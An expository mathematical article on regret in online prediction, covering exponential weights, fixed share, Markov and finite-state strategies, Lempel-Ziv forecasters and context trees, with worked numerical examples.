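# Regret against a set of strategies in online prediction

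## Online prediction, experts and regret

Online prediction is the problem of forecasting a sequence one outcome at a time, where each outcome is revealed before the next forecast. Examples include forecasting rain each day, guessing the next symbol in a data stream, and choosing moves in a repeated game. Learning theorists usually judge a forecasting method by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the member of a comparison class that did best in hindsight. In the textbook case, the class consists of fixed actions, such as announcing a 70% chance of rain every day. A more demanding standard uses a class of strategies, which are rules whose forecasts depend on the outcomes so far.

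Classical statistics predicts a sequence by assuming that a stationary random process generates it, then estimating that process from past data. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, drop this assumption. The outcomes may come from a deterministic mechanism, a random one, or an opponent who adapts to the forecasts, and any guarantee has to hold for every sequence.

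### The prediction game

The game lasts T rounds. Round t goes as follows:

1. The forecaster, which is the algorithm under judgement, announces a prediction pₜ.
2. The outcome yₜ appears.
3. The forecaster incurs a loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ).

When it predicts, the forecaster has the past outcomes y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ and no information about how the next one will arise.

Under these rules, no forecaster can guarantee a small total loss. Code rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, and let the forecast be a number between 0 and 1. Whatever the forecast, one of the two outcomes is at least 1/2 away from it, so for every forecaster there is a sequence on which its total loss is at least T/2, no better than random guessing. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, therefore aim for a loss only a little above that of the best expert in a group, whatever the outcomes. In their example, each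 expert states a probability of rain every morning, the forecaster sees these numbers and states its own, and everyone incurs a loss in the evening. This goal is reasonable because most sequences look random to the experts too, so the experts also do badly on them. The hard sequences are those with a structure that one expert exploits, because the forecaster has to find that expert quickly.

Four loss functions come up throughout the theory:

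- Absolute loss is |p − y|. If the forecaster tosses a biased coin and guesses "rain" with probability p, this is exactly the probability that the guess is wrong.
- Squared loss is (p − y)², which penalises large misses more than proportionally.
- Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% rain costs 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry.
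- Linear loss is the inner product of a prediction vector and an outcome vector. If the prediction is a probability distribution over several options and the outcome lists the cost of each option, the loss is the expected cost of a random draw.

The first and last of these depend on randomisation. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the standard example. Suppose a forecaster must pick one of two options, and an opponent then assigns a loss of 1 to that option and 0 to the other. After T rounds the forecaster has lost T, while one of the two options has lost at most T/2, so the forecaster's regret is at least T/2 however it chooses. Small regret becomes possible if the forecaster chooses only the probabilities and the opponent must set the losses before the option is drawn.

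### From fixed actions to strategies

In this literature, an expert is any source that supplies one prediction per round. In *Competing With Strategies*, Han, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) define a strategy π as a sequence of functions π₁, π₂, …, where πₜ takes the past outcomes y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ and returns a prediction for round t. Predicting the most recent outcome is a Markov strategy, since it uses only a fixed number of recent outcomes. Predicting the average of all past outcomes is another example of a strategy.

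A static expert is a strategy whose functions ignore their input. It is a list of predictions f₁, f₂, … made before the game starts, like an almanac that gives 60% for every day in November and 20% for every day in July. A fixed action is a static expert whose list repeats a single number a. Fixed actions are therefore a proper subset of static experts, which are a proper subset of strategies.

Some experts are not strategies. A meteorologist with a private barometer, for example, makes predictions that nobody could work out from the rain record. In the 1993 version of *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues call an expert "simulatable" if its next prediction can be calculated from the record so far. The forecaster can also work out what a simulatable expert would predict next week if the coming days turned out in some particular way. A strategy in the sense above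 is a simulatable expert.

For a comparison class Π of strategies, the regret after T rounds is

Regret = Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓ(πₜ(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), yₜ),

with both sums running from t = 1 to T, and with an infimum in place of the minimum if an infinite class has no best member. If Π contains only static experts, the second sum simplifies to Σₜ ℓ(fₜ, yₜ). If it contains only fixed actions, it simplifies further to Σₜ ℓ(a, yₜ). In every case the formula evaluates the comparator on the outcomes that actually occurred, which needs care when the outcomes themselves react to the forecasts.

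A ten-day example shows how regret depends on the class of strategies. Suppose the weather is 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, where 1 is wet and 0 is dry, and the forecaster predicts 1/2 every day, for a total absolute loss of 5. The best fixed action, predicting 1 every day, loses 3, so the regret is 2. If the class also includes a static expert that alternates three wet days with three dry ones, the regret rises to 4, because that expert errs only on day ten. Adding the strategy that predicts 1/2 on the first day and then repeats yesterday's weather leaves the regret at 4, because its loss of 2.5 is lower than that of any fixed action but higher than the alternating expert's. Enlarging a class can raise the regret but never lower it. The class of all static experts includes one that predicts every outcome correctly and has zero loss, and no forecaster can keep its regret small against that class.

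Orabona traces the history of the term "regret" to 1951, when the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing an action's payoff with that of the best action for the actual state of the world. John Milnor seems to have suggested the name that same year, but Savage disliked it because he found it "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and gave a randomised method whose average regret per round tends to zero.

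Thomas Cover worked out the first exact case in 1965. His class has two strategies, "always 0" and "always 1", under absolute loss. The minimax regret, which is the smallest regret that a forecaster can guarantee on every sequence, is then close to √(T/2π), or about 0.4√T. Coin flips show why no forecaster can do better. If T fair flips produce the outcomes, every forecaster loses T/2 on average. The better of the two fixed strategies loses the smaller of the number of ones and the number of zeros, which by chance averages about 0.4√T less than T/2. Every forecaster must therefore have at least that much regret on some sequence. For T = 1,000, this is about 12.6 excess errors.

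### Exponential weights

A simple case shows most of how a forecaster can keep its regret small against any finite list of N experts. Suppose every prediction is zero or one, and one expert never makes a mistake, but the forecaster doesn't know which one. The forecaster can follow the majority of the experts that have been right every time so far. Each mistake it makes eliminates at least half of the remaining experts, and at least one always remains, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With ten experts, it makes at most three mistakes, however many rounds there are.

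Elimination is too harsh if every expert sometimes errs. The natural repair is to shrink an expert's weight after a bad prediction and keep the expert on the list. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and Volodya Vovk, introduced methods of this kind in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the version that became standard goes by the name of exponential weights. Write fᵢ(t) for expert i's prediction in round t and Lᵢ(t) for its total loss over the first t rounds. With a learning rate η > 0, the weight of expert i in round t is

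wᵢ(t) = exp(−η Lᵢ(t−1)),

and the forecaster predicts the weighted average

pₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) fᵢ(t) / Σᵢ wᵢ(t).

All weights start at 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, prove that for absolute loss and binary outcomes, the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) gives

Regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

on every outcome sequence.

With N = 10 experts and T = 1,000 days, the learning rate is 0.136 and the bound is 33.9, so the forecaster makes at most about 34 more errors, in expectation, than the best expert. An expert that trails the leader by ten errors still has a quarter of the leader's weight. The leader has 30% of the total weight when the other nine experts all trail by ten errors, and 96% when they all trail by forty. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, rising to 59 for a thousand experts and 83 for a million. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book gives Hannan's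 original bound as N√(3mT/2) for N actions and m possible outcomes, which is 548 for ten actions and two outcomes over the same 1,000 days.

The proof is short enough to give whole. It tracks the total weight after t rounds,

W(t) = Σᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ(t)), with W(0) = N,

and bounds ln(W(T)/W(0)) from both sides. Let B be the best expert's total loss and L the forecaster's. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so W(T) ≥ exp(−ηB), and hence

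ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≥ −ηB − ln N.

For the other side, look at a single round. Let qᵢ be expert i's share of the total weight when round t begins. Then

W(t)/W(t−1) = Σᵢ qᵢ exp(−η |fᵢ(t) − yₜ|).

The right-hand side is an expectation: draw an expert at random with probabilities qᵢ, and let X be its loss. Hoeffding's inequality states that ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8 for any random variable X with values between 0 and 1. Here E[X] is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Because yₜ is either 0 or 1, and so sits at one end of the interval that holds all the predictions, the average of the distances |fᵢ(t) − yₜ| equals the distance of the average, which is |pₜ − yₜ|. That is the forecaster's own loss in round t. Adding up the rounds gives

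ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≤ −ηL + η²T/8.

Putting the two bounds together and dividing by η leaves

L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of starting with no idea which expert is good, and it falls as η grows. The second is the price of reacting to noise, and it rises with η. They are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where each contributes √(T ln N / 8), and the sum is the bound in the theorem. ∎

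The proof uses absolute loss only in the step where the average distance of the experts' predictions from the outcome equals the distance of their average prediction from the outcome. For any other loss that is convex in the prediction and takes values between 0 and 1, the forecaster's loss is at most the experts' average loss, by Jensen's inequality. That inequality is enough for the proof, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the same bound for all such losses in their book.

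This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. Letting the rate fall over time, as √(8 ln N / t), avoids this but roughly doubles the bound, from 34 to 68 in the example. If the forecaster knows beforehand that the best expert will lose only B in total, it can tune η to reduce the regret bound to √(2B ln N) + ln N. With ten experts and B = 50, that is about 17.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

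No other method can beat √((T/2) ln N) by much in general. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider the game in which an adversary picks both the experts' predictions and the outcomes, and show that its minimax regret approaches exactly this value as N and T grow. Exponential weights does slightly worse than optimal play but can be implemented in one line of code. How to play exactly optimally is still an open problem. In *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, Calder and Drenska (2026) study an adversary who ranks the experts by past performance and in each round advances either a chosen set of ranks or all the remaining ranks, each with probability one half. In the limit of long games, one choice of ranks is best throughout when there are at most five experts, but they proved that no single choice is always best when there are six or more.

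Growth with the square root of T, however, is specific to absolute loss and similar losses. Under log loss, exponential weights has regret at most ln N, with no dependence on T. Squared loss also allows smaller regret, at least when the comparators are fixed actions. Orabona opens with a game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1, in which the forecaster predicts the average of the past outcomes and has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T against the best fixed guess. The proof uses a hypothetical forecaster that includes the current outcome in its average before guessing. By an argument of Hannan's, this forecaster loses no more than the best fixed guess. The real forecaster's average lacks only the current outcome, which would move the average by at most 2/t in round t, so its loss is higher by at most 4/t. Summed over all rounds, these differences grow at most logarithmically. After a million rounds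 the bound is about 59, whereas the bound for ten experts under absolute loss is 1,073. The running average is itself a strategy in the sense defined earlier, used here to compete with fixed actions.

In the proof for exponential weights, the experts appear only in the ratio W(t)/W(t−1), as N current predictions between 0 and 1 and the losses these incur. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any such numbers, so the proof works whether an expert repeats a constant, reads from an almanac, computes a function of last week's weather or consults a barometer. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues noted this in 1993 when they contrasted their weighting algorithm, which uses only the experts' current predictions, with the exactly optimal strategy, which has to calculate what the experts will predict in future rounds. The regret bound is therefore the same for ten strategies as for ten fixed actions, at most 34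 in a thousand rounds, even if the best strategy errs far less often than any fixed action could.

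## Why low regret against fixed actions can say little

Rearranging the definition of regret gives

forecaster's total loss = best comparator's total loss + regret.

The theorems of online prediction bound only the regret. The best comparator's loss depends on the outcomes and the comparison class, and it can be large. If a forecaster stays within 34 errors of the best of ten fixed actions over a thousand rounds, it does well if that action makes 50 errors and badly if it makes 500.

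### An alternating sequence

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, … for T = 1,000 rounds, under absolute loss. A fixed prediction a loses a on each of the 500 zeros and 1 − a on each of the 500 ones, so its total loss is 500a + 500(1 − a) = 500, whatever a is. A forecaster that predicts 1/2 in every round therefore has zero regret against the class of all fixed actions, without using any of the outcomes. But the strategy "predict the opposite of the last bit" can err only in the first round, so it loses at most 1.

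A forecaster that tries to learn the best fixed action may do worse than one that ignores the data. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) considers the rule that predicts whichever bit has been more common so far and tosses a fair coin when the counts are equal. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the counts are equal before every odd-numbered round, so the rule errs in half of those rounds on average. Before every even-numbered round the zeros lead by one, so the rule wrongly predicts 0. Overall, it errs in 75% of rounds on average.

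The repaired forecaster raises its probability of predicting 1 gradually as the share of ones passes one half, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. On average, it makes at most √(T + 1) + 1/2 more errors than the best fixed action. In this example, that limits its regret to about 32, down from 250, but it is still wrong at least half the time on a sequence with an obvious pattern.

A forecaster can instead run exponential weights over four strategies: always 0, always 1, copy the last bit, and predict its opposite. Its regret is at most √(500 ln 4), or about 26, and the best of the four strategies loses at most 1, so its total loss is at most about 27. Its actual loss on this sequence is about 14 if the copying and opposing strategies both start from 1/2. With only the two fixed actions, the regret bound would be about 19 and the bound on total loss about 519. Adding the other two strategies raises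 the regret bound by about 8 but lowers the best strategy's loss from 500 to at most 1.

The regret can also be smaller. If the forecaster knew in advance that its best strategy would lose at most 1, it could tune its learning rate to limit its regret to about 3.

### Comparators that switch between actions

An older remedy lets the comparator switch between fixed actions. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) divide the sequence into segments and compare the forecaster with the best expert for each segment, though the forecaster doesn't know where the segments begin. Suppose it rains for 500 days and then stays dry for 500. Every fixed action loses 500, but a comparator that switches once from 1 (rain) to 0 (dry) loses nothing.

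Ordinary exponential weights adapts slowly to such a change, because "always 0" has to make up a deficit of 500 errors. The fixed-share algorithm of Herbster and Warmuth avoids this with one extra step. After each round it updates the weights as usual, scales them to add up to 1, and then replaces each weight v by (1 − α)v + α/N, where α is a small number and N is the number of experts. No weight can fall below α/N, so an expert with a poor record can recover quickly. With settings suited to one switch in a thousand rounds, "always 0" catches up about 21 days after the rain stops.

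Abernethy (2013), in *Fixed Share Forecaster*, derives the same method by treating every sequence of experts as an expert. If all sequences start with equal weight, exponential weights learns nothing from past losses, because every past sequence continues equally often with each expert, and so the experts always have equal weight in the next prediction. Fixed share corresponds to starting weights that favour sequences with few switches, and it stores only one weight for each of the N experts instead of one for each sequence.

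The price of switching appears in a bound that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove for losses between 0 and 1. Against comparators with at most m segments, and with the best choice of α and learning rate for that m,

Regret ≤ √((T/2) · (m ln N + T h(m/T))), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

The term m ln N accounts for not knowing which expert is best in each segment, and T h(m/T) accounts for not knowing where the segments begin. For the change from rain to drought, the bound is 89, far below a loss of 500.

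Switching hardly helps on the alternating sequence. Any segment has nearly as many zeros as ones, so each additional segment reduces the comparator's error count by only about 0.5 but raises the regret bound by much more. The table gives the figures for T = 1,000, rounded to whole errors.

| Comparison class | Best comparator's loss | Regret bound | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 and always 1 | 500 | 19 | 519 |
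| The same two, at most 1 switch | 499 | 89 | 588 |
| The same two, at most 9 switches | 495 | 177 | 672 |
| The same two, at most 999 switches | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Always 0, always 1, copy, opposite | at most 1 | 26 | 27 |

Only a comparator with 999 switches follows the sequence exactly. The guarantee against such comparators adds nothing, because predicting 1/2 in every round already ensures a loss of 500. Fixed share makes the same prediction when tuned for 999 switches, because the best α is then 1, which gives both actions equal weight in every round.

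Koolen's doctoral thesis, *Combining Strategies Efficiently* (2011), proves that the minimax regret against comparators that switch between 0 and 1 equals T/2 minus the expected loss of the best such comparator on T fair coin flips. When T = 1000 and comparators can switch up to 999 times, every sequence of flips has a comparator that fits it perfectly, so the minimax regret is exactly 500 and no algorithm can guarantee less.

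Allowing comparators even one switch raises the minimax regret over 100 rounds from about 4 to about 9, according to Koolen. The optimal forecaster has the same expected regret on every sequence, so its expected loss on 100 alternating bits is about 54 if it competes with fixed actions and about 58 if it competes with comparators that may switch once.

Han and colleagues object to fixed actions as a standard because even the best one may have a large loss, as illustrated above, and low regret is then uninteresting. They regard slowly changing comparators as progress but still call them "static" because, like fixed actions, they do not depend on past outcomes.

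A strategy that reacts to past bits can outperform a static expert even if the expert's list matches the original alternating sequence. Suppose the bits alternate for 1,000 rounds, except that round 501 repeats the bit from round 500. An expert whose list reads 0, 1, 0, 1, … is right for the first 500 rounds and wrong for the next 500. The strategy "predict the opposite of the last bit" errs in round 501 and is right again from round 502. A comparator that switches between fixed actions would need about a thousand segments to match this strategy's predictions.

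This objection applies only to switching between fixed actions. Fixed share, like exponential weights, can use strategies as experts. Consider 500 zeros followed by 1, 0, 1, 0, … for another 500 rounds. The best of the four strategies is "always 0", which loses 250, so exponential weights guarantees a total loss of at most about 276. A comparator that switches from "always 0" to "predict the opposite" after round 500 loses nothing, and fixed share over the four strategies guarantees a total loss of at most about 93.

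### Where fixed actions are a good standard

If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the best fixed action is as good as any strategy. Suppose it rains each day with probability 0.7, independently of other days. A prediction p then has expected loss 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which reaches its minimum of 0.3 at p = 1. Past weather doesn't help predict tomorrow's, so no strategy can have a lower expected loss on any day. A forecaster with low regret against "always 0" and "always 1" will have a total loss of about 300 over a thousand days, plus a small amount from learning that rain is more common. Koolen uses this argument only to check that the two fixed actions form a sensible class. Real weather tends to persist from one day to the next, so copying yesterday's weather may well beat any fixed prediction.

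The defence from repeated games is stronger because it assumes nothing about how the opponent behaves. In a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each player has a randomised choice of action that limits their expected loss to some value v per round, the lowest limit they can guarantee. Over T rounds, this randomised choice loses at most vT on average against the opponent's actual moves. That loss is a weighted average of the losses of fixed actions, so at least one fixed action also loses at most vT. A player with low regret against fixed actions therefore loses at most v plus regret/T per round on average, without needing to know v or work out the optimal randomised choice.

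Guessing an opponent's next bit is a game of this kind with v = 1/2. A loss of 500 in a thousand rounds is poor on the alternating sequence, but it is the best that anyone can guarantee against a perfect opponent. An opponent who alternates plays badly, and a forecaster that competes only with fixed actions need not exploit this. People are also imperfect opponents. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) mentions a "mind-reading" machine that Claude Shannon used to predict human decisions.

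Fixed-action methods are also useful as parts of forecasters that compete with strategies. The four strategies in the example are all the rules that choose 0 or 1 from the last bit alone. To compete with them, one can run one forecaster in the rounds after a 0 and another in the rounds after a 1, each competing only with "always 0" and "always 1". When the bits alternate, the first forecaster is used only when the next bit is 1 and the second only when it is 0, so each can learn a fixed action that is always correct.

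With exponential weights and a common learning rate, this pair makes the same predictions from the second round on as a single forecaster that weights the four strategies. This is because each strategy's loss is the sum of its losses after zeros and its losses after ones, so its weight is a product of one factor for each case.

Feder and colleagues use the same construction for any rule that summarises the past by one of S states, with one fixed-action forecaster for each state. Han and colleagues give a comparable reduction for strategies that multiply each of the last k outcomes by a constant and add the results. Competing with all such strategies becomes competing with the best fixed list of k constants.

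### The cost of a richer class

Including strategies can greatly lower the benchmark, but the set of strategies must be limited. Merhav and Feder explain that an unrestricted class, like the class of all static experts, always contains a perfect predictor, so the comparison amounts to fitting a predictor to outcomes that nobody had seen in advance. The same problem arises in dynamic regret when the comparator may change its action freely in every round.

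Adding a strategy to a limited class never raises the best comparator's loss, but it raises the regret bound. Koolen therefore recommends a class of moderate size whose members are all reasonable. What counts as moderate depends on the sequence and the number of rounds.

If a sequence repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 for 1,000 rounds, the last bit doesn't help predict the next one, because 0 and 1 are each followed by 0 about as often as by 1. The best of the four rules that use only the last bit has a total loss of about 500, and exponential weights guarantees a total of at most about 526. Sixteen rules predict from the last two bits, and one of them is right from the third round on. With these rules, the regret bound rises from 26 to 37, but the guaranteed total falls from about 526 to about 39.

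There are 2^(2^k) rules that use the last k bits, so the regret bound is √((T/2) · 2^k · ln 2), and each further bit of memory multiplies it by √2. For ten bits and 1,000 rounds the bound is 596, which is more than the loss from predicting 1/2 throughout, so the guarantee is useless even if one of the rules is perfect. Over a million rounds the bound for the same rules is about 18,800, or less than 2% of the rounds, which is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

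## Finite families of strategies as black-box experts

For N strategies, exponential weights has the same regret bound as for N fixed actions, √((T/2) ln N), because it uses only the experts' current predictions and past losses. Strategies take more computation than fixed actions, since the forecaster has to run N programs side by side and feed the real history y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ into each.

Some of those programs may themselves be learning algorithms. A forecaster that can't decide between plain exponential weights and fixed share can run both and treat them as the two experts of a third, higher-level copy of exponential weights. Over 10,000 rounds, the combination loses at most 59 more than whichever of the two does better. In general, if learner i has regret of at most Rᵢ against its own comparison class Πᵢ, then for every i at once

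combined total loss ≤ best loss in Πᵢ + Rᵢ + √((T/2) ln N).

The list of experts can even be infinite, provided their starting weights add up to 1. For an expert with starting weight w, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the bound. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) applies this to all primitive-recursive forecasters, roughly the programs in which every loop has a limit set before it starts. Expert e, counting from zero, has starting weight 1/((e+1)(e+2)) and joins at time e(e+1)/2, so only 141 experts take part in the first 10,000 rounds. The regret against each expert grows more slowly than T on every binary sequence. One of the experts is PPM (prediction by partial matching), a learning algorithm from data compression that does as well as possible in the long run on random sources whose statistics don't drift, so the combination does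 too. The construction is theoretical because some primitive-recursive programs take astronomically long to produce one prediction.

### Mixtures at no extra cost

Under absolute loss with outcomes 0 and 1, the regret bound for N strategies also holds against the infinite family of all their mixtures. In each round, a mixture predicts the weighted average of the N strategies' predictions, using fixed non-negative weights q₁, …, q_N that add up to 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that exponential weights over the N strategies has regret of at most √((T/2) ln N) against the best mixture.

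As in the proof for exponential weights, the absolute loss of an average prediction is the average of the losses when every outcome is 0 or 1. Adding up the rounds, and writing Lᵢ for the total loss of strategy i,

total loss of the mixture = q₁L₁ + … + q_N L_N ≥ min Lᵢ.

No mixture beats the best single strategy, so adding the mixtures to the class leaves the regret unchanged. ∎

The result depends on both assumptions. If the loss is squared and half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, "always 0" and "always 1" each lose T/2, but their equal mixture loses T/4. If the loss is absolute and every outcome is 1/2, the two strategies again lose T/2 each and the mixture loses nothing.

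### Rules that use the last k bits

A Markov strategy of order k bases its prediction on the last k bits, which form its context. There are 2^k contexts and hence 2^(2^k) deterministic rules. The class that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider is larger, because their rules may assign any probability to each context. One such rule predicts 0.3 after a 0 and 0.8 after a 1. It is a mixture of the four deterministic rules of order 1, with weights of 56% on copying the last bit, 24% on "always 1", 14% on "always 0" and 6% on predicting the opposite. Every rule in the larger class is a mixture of deterministic rules in this way, so the bound for the deterministic rules covers the whole class:

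Regret ≤ √(2^k T ln 2 / 2).

In the first few rounds there aren't yet k past bits, so Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi put k arbitrary bits in front of the sequence. For T = 10,000 the bound gives these values:

| Order k | Contexts | Deterministic rules | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 83 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 118 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 333 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | 1,884 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 10^1233 | 3,768 |
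| 13 | 8,192 | about 10^2466 | 5,328 |

From k = 13 the guarantee is useless, because the bound exceeds 5,000, the loss from always predicting 1/2.

Fair coin flips show that regret has to grow at this rate. On such a sequence, every forecaster makes T/2 errors on average. Each context comes up about T/2^k times, and the best rule in hindsight predicts the bit that followed it more often. By Cover's calculation for two fixed actions, this rule makes about 0.4√(T/2^k) fewer errors per context than the forecaster, or 0.4√(2^k T) fewer in all. For k = 5 and T = 10,000, the minimax regret is therefore at least about 226, compared with the guaranteed upper bound of 333.

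Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound of this form in another way. They pick out 2^(2^k/3) deterministic rules, any two of which disagree in at least a quarter of the contexts. On a random sequence, with probability at least one half, every two of these rules also disagree in more than an eighth of the rounds. Competing with so many rules that predict differently forces a regret of at least a constant times √(2^k T). The theorem establishes the rate of growth, but the constant is small and T must be at least 78,941 · k² · 4^k, which is about 316,000 rounds for k = 1 and 2 billion for k = 5.

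### One forecaster per context

With 4.3 billion rules at k = 5, running them all is hopeless. Fortunately, it is also unnecessary. The earlier method of running one forecaster after zeros and another after ones extends to any k, with a separate copy of exponential weights over "always 0" and "always 1" for each context. Let n₀(s) and n₁(s) count how often 0 and 1 have followed context s so far. In that context "always 0" has lost n₁(s) and "always 1" has lost n₀(s), so the prediction is

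p = 1 / (1 + exp(−η (n₁(s) − n₀(s)))).

For k = 5, the forecaster stores 32 differences. With the learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds (η = 0.133), it predicts 0.79 in a context that 1 has followed ten more times than 0 has.

As with a single bit of memory, these are exactly the predictions of exponential weights over all 2^(2^k) rules, because each rule's weight is a product with one factor for each context. The total weight of all the rules is

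∏ₛ (exp(−η n₁(s)) + exp(−η n₀(s))).

Expanding this product gives one term for each rule, since a rule is a choice of 0 or 1 in every context. In the weighted average for the current context, the factors for all other contexts appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel.

The same regret bound follows directly from the small forecasters. If context s occurs Tₛ times, its forecaster has regret at most (ln 2)/η + ηTₛ/8. Summing over the 2^k contexts gives 2^k (ln 2)/η + ηT/8, and the best choice of η makes this √(2^k T ln 2 / 2).

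This version needs T in advance, and its learning rate is set for all 2^k contexts, even those that never occur. Feder and colleagues instead apply their gradual rule for predicting the more common bit separately in each context. The rule needs no tuning, and its regret in a context that occurs Tₛ times is at most √(Tₛ + 1) + 1/2. A context that never occurs adds no regret. A sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 has only four different ten-bit contexts after the opening rounds, so over 10,000 rounds the bound for k = 10 is about 220, far less than the 1,884 in the table. In the worst case, however, the bound is about 3,872.

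The forecaster does not need to fix the order k in advance either. It can run thirteen of these learners, one for each order from 0 to 12, and combine them as experts. This adds at most 113 to the regret over 10,000 rounds. The regret bound is then simultaneously about 197 against rules of order 1, 446 against order 5 and 1,997 against order 10.

### Averages of past bits

A much smaller family can look further back. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider strategies that predict

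q₁yₜ₋₁ + q₂yₜ₋₂ + … + q_k yₜ₋ₖ,

where the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Each is a mixture of just k strategies of the form "repeat the bit from i rounds ago", so the mixture theorem gives, for k ≥ 2,

Regret ≤ √(T ln k / 2).

For T = 10,000, this is 107 with k = 10 and only 186 with k = 1,000. If a sequence repeats a pattern of up to k bits, one of the k strategies makes no errors once the pattern starts to repeat. On the alternating sequence, for example, the strategy that repeats the bit from two rounds ago does this.

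The family excludes many useful rules, including "predict the opposite of the last bit", which would need a negative coefficient. Suppose each bit differs from the one before it with probability 0.9, independently of earlier changes. Predicting the opposite of the last bit is wrong 10% of the time, while repeating the bit from two rounds ago is wrong 18% of the time. Strategies with negative or otherwise unrestricted coefficients require other methods, such as gradient descent.

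For averages, the constant in the bound is also the best possible in the limit of long games and large k. The proof again uses coin flips, coded as random signs Z₁, Z₂, …. Repeating the bit from i rounds ago does better than T/2 by ½ Σₜ ZₜZₜ₋ᵢ. Although all k strategies copy the same sequence, these sums behave in the limit like k independent normal variables with mean zero. The largest of k independent standard normal variables averages about √(2 ln k) for large k, and multiplying by ½√T gives √(T ln k / 2). On random data, then, k delayed copies of one sequence are as hard to compete with as k unrelated experts. For k = 10 and T = 10,000, the same argument gives a minimum regret of about 77, compared with 107 from the formula, because the approximation is inaccurate for k as small as ten.

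### Finite-state predictors and Lempel-Ziv parsing

A finite-state predictor has S states. Its current state determines its prediction, and the current state and the next bit together determine the next state. A Markov rule of order k is a special case with 2^k states, one for each context. Other finite-state predictors can use information from arbitrarily long ago. For example, two states are enough to record whether the current run of ones has odd or even length, but no Markov rule of fixed order k can do this, because the run may be longer than k.

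There are S^(2S) ways to connect the S states of a finite-state machine and 2^S ways to assign a prediction of 0 or 1 to each state. With ten states and a fixed starting state, that makes about 10^23 machines. Treating them as black-box experts would give a reasonable regret bound of 515 over 10,000 rounds, but no computer could run them all. Running a separate forecaster for each context doesn't solve this, because every way of connecting the states divides the rounds differently.

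Feder and colleagues avoid the problem by showing that long contexts can stand in for states. For every sequence,

error rate of the best order-k rule ≤ error rate of the best S-state machine + √(ln S / (2(k + 1))).

For each j from 0 to k, the proof uses a predictor that is given the last j bits and the machine's state just before them. These determine the machine's current state, so the predictor does at least as well as the machine. Its advantage over the best order-j rule is at most a constant times the square root of the information that the old state adds about the next bit. One of S states carries at most log₂ S bits of information, which limits the total added across all k + 1 values of j. The average is therefore at most (log₂ S)/(k + 1) bits. Longer contexts can only improve the best rule, so the gap at order k is no larger than the average gap.

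The inequality is weak for any practical k. Even for two-state machines, it guarantees a gap below ten percentage points only once k reaches 34, which requires 17 billion contexts. It is useful because it implies that a forecaster that keeps increasing k matches every finite-state predictor in the limit. Merhav and Feder (1993), in *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences*, extend the comparison between long-memory Markov machines and finite-state machines to other loss functions.

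The order must not grow too quickly, because each context has to come up often enough for its forecaster to learn. Feder and colleagues divide time into segments and use order k in segment k, which lasts at least αₖ2^k rounds, where αₖ grows without limit. If αₖ = 100k, for instance, the forecaster reaches order 10 after about 819,000 rounds. The order can therefore grow only about as fast as log T. With such a schedule, the forecaster's error rate approaches that of the best S-state machine for every S.

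Lempel-Ziv parsing, a technique from data compression, increases the order without any schedule. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that is not already a phrase. The sequence 00101010100 becomes

0 | 01 | 010 | 1 | 0100.

Feder and colleagues turn this into a forecaster whose context is the part of the current phrase seen so far, again with a small forecaster for each context. Only the first k bits of a phrase have a context shorter than k. As phrases get longer, these bits make up a vanishing share of the sequence, and on the rest the method has at least as much context as an order-k rule, so it also matches every finite-state predictor in the long run. But it learns slowly because the number of contexts is nearly proportional to T. For any fixed k, the bound on its excess error rate over the best order-k rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T).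 With logarithms to base 2, that factor is 0.22 after a million bits and 0.18 after a billion.

### Context trees

Fixed-order rules always use the same number of past bits as context, even though fewer are often enough. A context tree lets this number vary. The predictor reads backwards from the latest bit, branching left or right at each step, and stops when it reaches a leaf. Suppose the next bit depends on how many zeros have appeared since the last 1, up to a maximum of ten. A tree for this has 11 leaves, while the order-10 rules distinguish 1,024 contexts.

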